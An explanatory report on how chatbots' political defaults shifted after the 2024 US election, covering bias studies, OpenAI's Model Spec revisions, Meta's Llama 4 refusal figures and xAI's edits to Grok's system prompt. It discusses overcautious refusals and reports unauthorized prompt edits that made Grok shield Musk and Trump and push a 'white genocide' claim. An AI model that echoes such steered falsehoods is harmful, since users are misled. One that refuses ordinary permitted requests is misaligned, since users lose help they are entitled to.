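# How Chatbots' Political Defaults Changed After the 2024 US Election

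## What is a chatbot's political default, and where did it stand before 2025?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Meta AI run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Hundreds of millions of people ask them questions, some of them political. After the US presidential election of November 2024, several of the companies announced changes in how their models handle politics, and in 2025 the federal government began to set terms for the models it buys. This report distinguishes stated changes, which companies announce, from measured changes, which researchers find by asking earlier and later models the same questions. The two often differ, so it matters which one a claim is based on.

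A chatbot's political default is how it handles a political question when neither the user nor a business customer (a company that builds the model into its own product) has told it what stance to take. A default can have a lean, meaning a tendency to favour left-wing or right-wing positions as those words are used in US politics. It can also be to take no position at all.

Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues put 30 questions to 24 models, including whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two of the replies on the death penalty. One, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, supported abolition because execution allows no second chance. It left out victims' families and deterrence, and readers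 rated it left-leaning. The other, from a Google model, gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided, but it was not a default answer because the researchers had told the model to be neutral.

Gemini has since given balanced answers without any such instruction. When the Washington Post asked newer models a similar set of questions, with instructions only about length and style, Gemini offered both left and right positions in more than 90% of its answers (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, though most Americans have long supported it.

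A chatbot can also refuse to answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave chatbots two political quizzes in 2025 and pressed them to pick from the listed answers. Google's Gemini never picked one, replying that as an AI it had no political beliefs. In another test it argued both sides, and the form of the question probably accounts for much of the difference. Studies also define refusal differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) separates declining to answer from answering without taking a position, but counts both as refusals. By that definition, a careful two-sided answer about the death penalty is a refusal, though most readers wouldn't see it as one.

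A model's default is also different from what it can write on request. A student who asks for an essay in defence of capital punishment will often get one, whatever position the model takes by default. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, mapped both for 27 models by having each write essays, first with no assigned role and then in a series of extreme political roles. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a clearly left-wing and socially liberal default, but in its roles it covered about two thirds of the political map. DeepSeek-R1 had a default near the centre and covered about 1% of the map.

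### Where a default comes from

Developers set a default in four places, and they differ a good deal in how fast anyone can change them.

A chatbot's training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The result, which researchers call a base model, was trained on arguments for and against the death penalty in whatever proportions the collection held them. It is not yet an assistant, and Timoneda explains that a base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with another question, such as what the capital of Germany is.

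Post-training teaches the model to answer requests. Developers first train it on examples of requests paired with good replies, and a few thousand pairs can be enough for it to answer new kinds of requests too. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and human raters rank them. Developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the chatbot until its answers get high predicted rankings. Increasingly, another AI does some of the rating. If raters consistently rank two-sided answers on the death penalty above one-sided ones, the model learns to give two-sided answers, and will probably do so on questions raters never saw. Consistently ranking one-sided answers higher would have the opposite effect, and either can happen without anyone intending it.

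Raters need instructions, and written behaviour rules provide them. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. To write such rules, a company has to decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and how the chatbot should respond to a user who disagrees.

The fourth place is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. A company can use it to tell the model to give both sides on contested issues or to avoid those issues. Companies can also put filters around the model that block some requests or alter some answers before the user sees them.

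A developer can change the system prompt and the filters within hours, because the model itself stays the same. A short instruction can have a large effect, as the neutral answer on the death penalty in Hall's study shows. To change what a model learned from its bulk text in pre-training, a developer has to train a new model. Changing the post-training takes a new training run and new testing, but the run can be small. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on 31,848 snippets of right-leaning text, partly from magazines such as *National Review* and partly written by GPT-3.5 itself. The snippets came to 6.8 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with a pre-training collection, and they moved the model to the right on political tests. A similar quantity of left-leaning text moved another copy to the left.

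A company can edit its written rules in an afternoon, but the new wording affects answers only once someone trains a model on it or copies it into a system prompt. This is one reason the change a company states can differ from the change researchers measure, even if nobody has lied.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of the four produced an answer. In July 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, disliked one of the chatbot's replies and promised a fix by morning. The next day Grok answered the same question differently. Brookings considered further training the most likely cause of such shifts, but an edited system prompt would work just as quickly. Many testers reach models through an API, the direct connection that software developers use, and supply their own system prompt, so they may never see the one that shapes answers in the consumer app.

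### The baseline in 2024

Rozado's paper is also the usual baseline for later comparisons. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok. These tests are fixed-answer quizzes designed to place people on a political scale. Each model took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 tests.

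The main criticism concerns the procedure. Rozado gave the model each quiz item in a fresh conversation, adding neutral phrases that urged it to choose one of the allowed answers. GPT-3.5 then matched the reply to one of those answers, and on a sample of 119 replies it agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time. If a model declined or gave a reply that fitted no option, the program tried again, up to ten times. On average, 11% of replies were unusable for these reasons, compared with 33% for GPT-4, mostly because it said it had no political preferences.

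Most of the models came out left of centre on most of the tests. The Political Compass, the best known of the quizzes, gives scores from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis, which is moderately left and moderately libertarian. On a quiz that matches people with American parties, they agreed significantly more with the Democrats and the Greens than with the Republicans. The only exception was the Nolan Test, which placed most models in the centre, and Rozado could not explain why.

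Rozado also tested five base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, which scored near the centre. But their scores were similar to those of a program that picks answers at random, and human and automatic readings of their replies matched only 56% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that the lean enters in post-training, and Rozado called this part of the work inconclusive. A follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), found the same pattern on three tests, but the same doubt applies because incoherent answers can average out to the middle.

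Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) challenged the quizzes themselves in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Real users seldom ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", and the Political Compass has no neutral option. The team gave the test's 62 statements to ten models, listing the answer options but not requiring a choice. Every model often failed to pick an option, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. The team closely read 100 of the replies that picked no option. The model disclaimed any opinion in 95% of them, argued both sides in 63%, and refused outright in only 6%.

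The wording of the prompt also changed the scores. When the team asked Mistral 7B, a small French model, how it "perceives" a statement instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score went from −3.6 to −6.0. Such rewordings shifted Mistral and GPT-3.5 by more than the distance the Political Compass website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. When the team asked both models for a blog post or an opinion piece with a clear stance, their answers reversed on roughly a third of the statements, always from agreement to disagreement. On economic statements, about two thirds of the changes went from left to right.

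Rozado replied that random answers would not keep leaning the same way. Scores varied little between retakes (by about 8% at the median), even though the phrases wrapped around the questions changed each time, and the direction was much the same across models and tests. This is a good response to the charge of randomness, and the critics' own results partly support it, since both of their models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten wordings. It does not answer the complaint about forced choice, which Rozado accepted as the more valid criticism.

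The essays that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi collected help a little here, since the models wrote freely and a grader scored the text afterwards. With no role assigned, 15 of the 27 models scored on the economic left, 12 in the centre and none on the right. GPT-4 was almost exactly in the middle. So the direction of the lean is the same under a different method, but its size depends heavily on how one asks. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, similarly argues that much of the wider literature is methodologically poor but agrees on the direction too consistently to dismiss.

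The unforced replies are arguably better evidence of the default in the strict sense. If an ordinary user in early 2024 asked GPT-4 for its view of a political statement, it would mostly have given a disclaimer and some arguments for each side. The left lean appeared when someone insisted on a choice. Rozado's scores remain a useful baseline, provided that later researchers insist on a choice in the same way.

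### Gemini's pictures and the change of climate

Public attention to political bias in AI began with images. In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people. On 21 February, users of X began to post its pictures of the American Founding Fathers as people of colour, and others soon found similarly inaccurate pictures of popes and Nazis. Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist", according to Morris (2024), *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Google switched off images of people on 22 February.

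Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for a football player would not always produce the same ethnicity, but had failed to account for requests where a range makes no sense. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. On this account, a correction for one kind of bias went too far, and nobody had set out to rewrite history. Many conservatives saw the images as a reflection of the company's ideology. In July 2025, President Trump still cited the altered popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings as an example in an order on "woke AI" printed in the Federal Register (2025).

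The complaint gained political power when Trump won the election in November 2024. On 12 November he named Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy to lead a government efficiency effort, as Allison (2024) reported in *Trump says Musk, Ramaswamy to lead government efficiency effort*. Musk, who owned a chatbot company and loudly criticized its rivals, was about to have a role in government.

Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to chair the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Meta accusing it of belonging to a "censorship cartel" and raised the possibility of a government review of its content moderation, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A few weeks later, on 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive announced a new policy in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025). Meta would replace its fact-checkers with notes written by users, starting in the United States. It would also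 drop restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, recommend political posts again, and move its moderation teams out of California, with US content review based in Texas. Zuckerberg called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" and promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that press American companies to censor.

Zuckerberg presented all this as a return to Meta's roots in free expression. Meta might also have been responding to Carr's letter, and the video gives no way to separate the two motives. The new rules governed what people could post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and the video didn't mention chatbots. Trump addressed the models themselves on 23 January, days after taking office, when he signed an order on American leadership in AI that called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (quoted in George Mason University,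 2025).

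## What did OpenAI and Meta say they changed in early 2025?

Within three months of Trump's inauguration, OpenAI and Meta had both announced changes in how their models handle politics. OpenAI rewrote its behaviour rules, the Model Spec. Anyone can compare the old and new versions, but they show only how OpenAI wanted its models to behave. Meta published figures on how often its new model, Llama 4, refused political questions or gave strongly slanted answers. Outsiders cannot check these figures because Meta did not publish the questions or the scoring.

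### The Model Spec before and after

OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) on 8 May. It was meant to guide OpenAI's researchers and the people who write and rate training examples. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, though parts of it came from guidelines its raters already followed.

Two of the draft's defaults covered politics. Under "Assume an objective point of view", OpenAI told the model to have no personal opinions, to avoid loaded terms, and to give the strongest reasoning for each significant view. Under "Don't try to change anyone's mind", it told the model to "inform, not influence". The model was supposed to explain how much support each view has and to avoid overemphasizing opinions with little support. Neither default required it to give every view equal space.

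In a comment on the objectivity rule, OpenAI predicted that the rule would be the most contentious of its principles because people disagree about what is objective and true. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted the comment in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024). Mowshowitz wrote that having no opinions might be a reasonable default and a way to escape blame, but that it becomes "endlessly frustrating" if the user can't switch it off. The rule against changing minds seemed even stranger to Mowshowitz, who argued that it is good when accurate information changes someone's mind and that the model should challenge users who ask for it.

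OpenAI published a much longer version of its Model Spec on 12 February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Most of the political rules are now in a chapter called "Seek the truth together", which begins by forbidding the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. OpenAI's examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with a controversial topic.

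That last item is the clearest change of principle. In 2024 OpenAI had already marked one refusal to talk about presidents as a bad answer, but it had no general rule. In 2025 it added one, "No topic is off limits", on the grounds that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

OpenAI's broader justification is what it calls intellectual freedom, the freedom "to have, hear, and discuss ideas". One person who avoids talking about abortion has no effect on public debate, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might. OpenAI therefore told the model not to avoid topics in a way that, if repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life.

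OpenAI kept the name of its objectivity rule but made the rule more detailed. On factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model should plainly call slavery and genocide wrong. It also warned against false neutrality on questions with no valid opposing view. OpenAI acknowledged one drawback of the rule, which is that the model may stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong.

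Users and business customers can override this neutrality. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business customer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

### The same questions in both versions

OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample questions and marks possible answers as good or bad. Several questions appear in both versions of the rules, so readers can see what the rewrite changed in practice.

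| User's question or statement | Good answer, May 2024 | Good answer, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Do you believe in affirmative action? | No opinion; gives the main argument on each side, or offers to | Nearly the same |
| Is the current or the former president better? | No political beliefs; offers to discuss both | The same |
| The Earth is flat (the user insists) | Everyone may believe what they like; the model is not there to persuade | Scientific consensus disagrees; the model is not there to persuade |
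| Argue that Stalin was a good leader | Writes the argument after a passage on the deaths he caused | Writes the argument, with the deaths in the opening sentence |
| Don't all lives matter? (after a question on Black lives) | Yes, with a note on how people have used the phrase | The same |

Affirmative action is the most useful of these because it is still disputed in American politics. In the longer 2024 answer, the model says it has no opinion, explains that supporters see affirmative action as a way to level the playing field for marginalized groups while critics see it as discrimination, and asks what the user thinks. The answer OpenAI approved in 2025 is almost the same, but it opens with "I believe that it's a complex topic" and drops the disclaimer. A shorter answer, in which the model says it has no opinions but offers to present several perspectives, is identical in both versions.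 A user who asked about affirmative action would have had trouble telling which version of the rules the model was following.

The flat-Earth answer did become slightly firmer about the facts. In the 2024 version, the model first mentions the scientific consensus but gives way when the user insists. In the 2025 version, it repeats that the consensus is against the user, though it still declines to argue. The change has no obvious partisan direction.

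OpenAI also became more willing to let the model persuade users who ask it to. In a new example, a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, and the model should make the case for taxes. OpenAI marks as wrong a reply that the user is entitled to an opinion and the model isn't there to convince anyone. In 2024 it had approved a similar reply to the flat-Earther, who hadn't invited an argument. The earlier draft also already let the model present any side when asked. But the new example settles a tension that Mowshowitz had pointed out with the example of a man with a "change my mind" sign.

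Some other new examples address complaints common among conservatives. The model should say yes when asked whether it is acceptable to celebrate Independence Day, and OpenAI rejects a reply that dwells on the nation's failings, calling it heavy-handed. The model should provide SAT scores by ethnicity when a user asks for them. It should also answer "Yes" when asked whether misgendering one person would be acceptable to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI deleted "and avoid reinforcing stereotypes" from the sentence about treating all demographics equally, but it added a separate rule against discrimination that users cannot override.

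Other additions have no such slant. The approved answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy describes the benefits for public services and then the risk that investment falls and capital leaves the country. The model should also write a critique of OpenAI on request and give a frank account of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Some press coverage overstated the revision. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* (2025) accused OpenAI of removing safeguards and presented the answer about "all lives matter" as something the chatbot would soon start saying, but the same exchange was in the 2024 draft. The default on contested policy questions was already two-sided and did not change. The larger changes were to how OpenAI treated refusals and the language it used to explain its rules.

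### Limits on political content

OpenAI kept its limits on hate and made the written rules stricter. In 2024 the instruction to discourage hate was a default. In 2025 OpenAI made the ban on hateful content about protected groups a platform-level rule, which neither users nor business customers can override. The ban on praising or aiding violent extremism has the same status. The model can explain what the Islamic State is but must not write a recruitment pamphlet for it.

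OpenAI now forbids the model to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group. This limit, the one that matters most for elections, was not in the 2024 draft. The model may write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice, but not a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, or social media posts that exploit the economic anxieties of young adults in Britain to turn them against the government.

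In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters tells the model that he cares about AI policy, plans to vote for Candidate X and wants his view tested. The model should decline to tailor its persuasion to him but still offer relevant information and the general case for Candidate Y. OpenAI explains that if the model did tailor its arguments, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Arguments that fit a user's interests are hard to distinguish from arguments tailored to him, and the model has to make that distinction during the conversation.

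OpenAI said it was cautious because its models were becoming more persuasive. Its separate usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including mass-producing political messages. "No topic is off limits" therefore applies to discussion, and the models would still refuse a campaign's request for targeted advertising.

### OpenAI's reasons and the question of timing

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI attributed the update to outside feedback, its own research and nine months of experience with the first version. It had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and it credited them with some of the changes. The announcement did not mention the election or the new administration.

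Miles Brundage, who had led policy work at OpenAI before leaving, posted on the day of the release that he would "not be shocked" if it involved some "trying to impress the new administration." Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* (2025) includes the post and a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the changes had no political motive and reflected a long-held belief in open discussion.

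Brundage said he had not yet read the whole document. He was mainly suspicious of the timing and framing of the release, and he thought every company had the same incentive. The differences between the two versions are consistent with that suspicion, since the framing changed much more than the answers. They would also be consistent with a company that wanted fewer needless refusals and had been working on the text for months. OpenAI lists protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm as a goal in both the February version and the October version (OpenAI, 2025). That goal would give a company reason to think about a new government, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI rewrote anything to please one.

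In the same week, OpenAI removed the warnings that told ChatGPT users when they had violated its policies. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT* (2025), the company said the change was purely cosmetic and did not affect the model's outputs. If so, ChatGPT may have seemed less restricted to some users even though its answers were the same.

OpenAI's edit to a policy proposal in January is harder to interpret. In *OpenAI Starts Its Trump Strategy; CES Shows Not Everything Needs AI* (2025), the reporter Stephanie Palazzolo describes asking Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whether OpenAI would follow Meta, which had just loosened its moderation rules. Lehane pointed to the forthcoming proposal and its section on letting users personalize their AI tools. The text Palazzolo described said that models should be "politically unbiased by default". The version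 OpenAI released on 13 January omitted that phrase, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025), which cited TechCrunch. OpenAI confirmed the edit, described it as streamlining, and said that other documents, including the Model Spec, covered objectivity.

The proposal had a political audience. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) announced that the company's chief executive would launch the work at a gathering in Washington on 30 January. *Star-Spangled AI* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the proposal as partly an attempt to woo the incoming administration with conservative-friendly language. But that motive doesn't explain the deletion well, because a company courting Trump had good reason to keep a promise of political neutrality. OpenAI also retained its objectivity rule a month later,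 so the streamlining explanation may be true.

### The Model Spec since February 2025

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the document's political rules from September 2025 to August 2026. In September 2025 OpenAI clarified some wording in "Seek the truth together", mostly about confidential instructions, and made other improvements after a public consultation. It also replaced curt refusals with what it calls safe completion, in which the model helps as far as it safely can and is open about the limits. Later revisions dealt mainly with mental health and teenagers.

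The August 2026 update could indirectly affect political answers because it clarifies how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. Political questions often contain these, such as a claim about a stolen election or an invented crime statistic, which the model may need to correct before answering.

OpenAI's justification has also stayed much the same. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, still appeals to human autonomy and intellectual freedom. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

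In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the document significantly better than its best system from May 2024 on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It believed that most of the gain came from better training and only some from the new rules. In a later evaluation, OpenAI put compliance for its later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. Both results cover the entire document, including its rules on formatting and tone, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle politics. OpenAI did not publish a dedicated test of political bias until October 2025.

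### Meta's figures for Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its announcement included a short passage on bias, which 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* (2025) quotes. Meta said it was well known that all leading language models had "historically" leaned left on debated political and social topics, and it blamed the training data available on the internet. It said it wanted to remove this bias so that Llama could "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and not favour some views over others.

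Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of the time on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for its predecessor, Llama 3.3. It also reported that "unequal response refusals" were below 1% on a set of debated questions. Meta did not define the term, but it presumably means that the model answers a request from one political side and refuses the matching request from the other. On a set of contentious topics, Llama 4 answered with a "strong political lean" half as often as Llama 3.3, a rate Meta called comparable to Grok's.

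Meta did not publish the questions or the scoring rules. It also did not say who or what judged the answers, or how strong a lean had to be before it counted. The drop in refusals from 7% to below 2% could reflect quite different changes in behaviour, depending on whether Meta counted replies that take no position as refusals. The claim about lean is even harder to use because Meta gave only a ratio. The share of strongly slanted answers could have fallen from 40% with Llama 3.3 to 20% with Llama 4, or from 4% to 2%, in which case there was little to fix.

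Fewer refusals also do not mean less bias, because a model that stops refusing will show whatever lean it has. Meta's figure for strong lean is therefore its most relevant result, but it is also the least specified and doesn't show whether the lean was left or right. A model could halve its rate of strongly slanted answers by becoming more neutral, which is what Meta said it wanted, without giving more right-wing answers than before.

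Headlines focused on the comparison with Grok. interest.co.nz's *Facebook owner Meta stirs up controversy with new Llama 4 AI* (2025) described Llama 4 as cleaned of its political leanings, which made it more like Musk's model. But a rate similar to Grok's is not evidence that Llama 4 is neutral or leans right. Readers could easily infer a move to the right because Musk sells Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but TechCrunch noted that he has also admitted Grok is often more politically correct than he would like.

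Meta's explanation that the political lean comes from internet text is weaker than its claim about the lean's direction, because Rozado's tests of base models had not settled where the lean comes from. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* (2025) pointed out that Meta had not disclosed Llama 4's training data, so outsiders cannot check Meta's explanation for this model.

### Meta's aim and its critics

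Meta's aim is easy to defend in principle. If a chatbot writes one student's essay in favour of gun control but refuses to write another's against it, the second student gets a worse product because of their politics. That is unfair whichever side is right about guns, so it makes sense to measure unequal refusals. Overcautious refusals are a nuisance too, and Google had admitted to them in Gemini a year earlier. A company whose models are used across a whole country also has some reason to want people of all parties to trust them.

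In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Jesse Dodge, a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called refusals "an important part of building a model" that many people can use, and wondered why a company would advertise having fewer. Meta could answer that its figure covers only debated political and social topics, and that a model can discuss immigration freely and still refuse to help build a weapon. That is a reasonable answer, but "debated social topics" might include requests to demean a group of people. Without seeing the questions behind Meta's figure, nobody can tell whether the refusals it eliminated were needless.

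404 Media objected to Meta's choice of problem. A large body of research shows AI systems discriminating by race, gender and nationality, but Meta had used "bias" to mean political slant. The Present Age's *Meta's Right Turn* (2025) also accused Meta of attending to a perceived political bias at the expense of a more harmful kind. A company can work on both, and Meta did not announce that it would stop working on discrimination. The critics are right, though, that progress on one would not show progress on the other. A model could give balanced answers about immigration and still rate a job application lower because of the applicant's name.

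The linguist Emily Bender objected that Meta never explained which questions deserve a treatment of both sides, or whom the bias was supposed to harm, according to a summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. This is probably the most serious of the objections, because every balanced answer depends on someone first deciding that the question is open. Presenting two sides is balanced when the question is the death penalty, but few people would want it for whether vaccines cause autism, and Meta gave no rule for telling the cases apart.

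GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organization, found that Llama 4 referred to conversion therapy in reply to some queries. Conversion therapy is the discredited practice of trying to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. In AI Magazine (2025), a GLAAD spokesperson argued that treating junk science as equal to established research legitimizes falsehoods, and noted that all the major medical and psychological organizations have condemned the practice. The finding would point to a serious failure if Llama 4 listed conversion therapy as an option, but not if it mentioned the practice and accurately reported the medical consensus against it. A handful of queries is also too few to establish how often Llama 4 gives either kind of answer.

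OpenAI's rules address GLAAD's complaint by requiring the model to give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. An answer about conversion therapy should therefore say clearly that the medical profession rejects the practice. Meta's stated goal of not favouring some views over others has no such qualification. Read literally, it would require the kind of false balance that GLAAD described, though Meta may not have meant it literally.

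Critics also questioned Meta's motives. Gizmodo described Zuckerberg as working hard to win favour with the administration, and the announcement came three months after he promised to work with Trump. As with OpenAI, the timing is suggestive, but the company's internal reasons are unknown. Whether Meta's claims about Llama 4 were true matters more than its motives, and the best outside evidence is unflattering. Anthropic, a competitor, later gave the model 66% for even-handedness, meaning equally good help with matched requests from opposing sides.

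### The Starbuck settlement and later scrutiny

Later in April 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation. Starbuck, known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, said Meta AI had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, they said Meta had made great progress on accuracy and reducing such bias since it began talking with him.

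The lawsuit was about a false statement of fact rather than political lean. A chatbot can falsely accuse people of any party of crimes, and fixing that would not change its answers on taxes or abortion. The advisory role is more relevant to political defaults because it gave a committed participant in the dispute over bias some influence on how Meta handles it. Meta released no measurements with the statement, so it is unknown whether the advice changed any answers.

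In 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*. The ​report tested models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on criticism of governments. It found that some of the most widely used models were significantly less likely to criticize regimes that restrict free expression. Meta's 2025 figures would not have revealed this problem, because a model can have a very low average refusal rate across debated topics and still be less critical of particular governments.

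## How did xAI steer Grok's political answers?

xAI's changes to Grok are easier to follow than those OpenAI and Meta announced, which outsiders could barely check. xAI made many of its changes in the system prompt, and users and later the company itself published the wording. Musk also complained about individual answers in posts on X, the social network he owns, where Grok replies to users' posts.

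### What xAI wanted from Grok

Musk has said Grok should be "politically neutral" and "maximally truth-seeking", according to The New York Times' *How Elon Musk is remaking Grok in his image*. He has accused other AI companies of letting "woke" political correctness get in the way of the truth, and promised that xAI would have "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not", as quoted in Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*.

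Neutrality and truth-seeking can conflict. A chatbot can stay neutral on whether to ban a type of gun by describing both positions. But if a user asks whether left-wing or right-wing extremists have killed more people, a truth-seeking chatbot has to report what the evidence favours, and the answer will please one side. Several of the disputes over Grok in 2025 were about factual questions like this one.

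Grok often failed to give the answers Musk wanted. According to TechCentral, when the commentator Jordan Peterson complained that Grok was "woke", Musk replied that it had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense". Meta gave a milder version of the same explanation for Llama 4.

xAI also tried to change Grok through the people who rate its answers, whom it calls tutors. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* reported that a training document told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Sample questions asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, and whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

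Business Insider's report is fairly well supported, since the outlet reviewed internal documents and spoke to seven current and former employees. Built In's description of reviewers told to challenge answers on feminism and socialism comes from the same reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm the report. The sample questions are weaker evidence of a slant than they look, because OpenAI put almost the same question about misgendering into its Model Spec that month, and a company can use such questions simply to check that a model's answers show a sense of proportion.

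The instruction to watch for "woke ideology" is stronger evidence of a slant, unless xAI gave tutors a matching warning about right-wing ideology. A rater who looks for one side's errors will find more of them, and post-training will then push the model away from that side. But the instructions did not make Grok 3, which came out the same month, a conservative chatbot. The LessWrong essay *Grok Grok* described it as "rather woke and extremely anti-Trump and anti-Musk". The tutors' work may have come too late for Grok 3, or the rest of its training may have outweighed it.

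### Two unauthorized edits, February and May 2025

Within days of Grok 3's release, users asked it who deserved the death penalty and posted replies naming Trump and Musk. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's engineering chief, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the patch was an added instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such questions.

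On 23 February, users found another instruction in Grok's system prompt, this one to ignore any source that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The instruction protected both Musk, who owned xAI, and Trump, whose administration Musk was then working for.

Babuschkin confirmed the edit and said xAI had reversed it after users complained. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said reviewers had missed the change. He also cited the visible prompt as proof of xAI's openness, but The Decoder pointed out that the prompt instructed Grok never to reveal it.

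By 13 April, Grok 2 and Grok 3 had both stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, and instead replied that the largest source was hard to identify. The Decoder took this as a sign of deliberate modification because Grok kept giving the new answer when questions were reworded or followed up. That is plausible, but the new answer is also easier to defend, since there is no agreed way to rank people by the misinformation they spread. In the same test, Grok said that the threat from climate change "depends on perspective and priorities". Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* likewise reported that a new version of Grok was promoting fringe climate views that observers had not seen from it before.

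In May, during unrelated conversations, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk has repeated. Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real, according to Xataka On's *'Major Fail'*. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence, but xAI then admitted to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt.

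xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The first published version told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", as the article *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* noted. It also warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The employee's edit was gone, but scepticism towards the mainstream was xAI's official policy.

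Twice in three months, xAI blamed a politically charged change to Grok on one employee. If both explanations are true, neither change reflected company policy, but one person could alter what Grok told the public about politics without a reviewer stopping it.

### "Politically incorrect", July 2025

In June, an X user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on a fix. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) noted that Grok's statement had been true since at least 2001.

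Musk also objected to Grok's sources. After Grok cited Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group he was suing, he wrote "Shame on you" to the chatbot and said it would be updated that week, Musk Watch reported. He talked about rewriting "the entire corpus of human knowledge" to remove errors, which would mean changing what Grok learns in pre-training.

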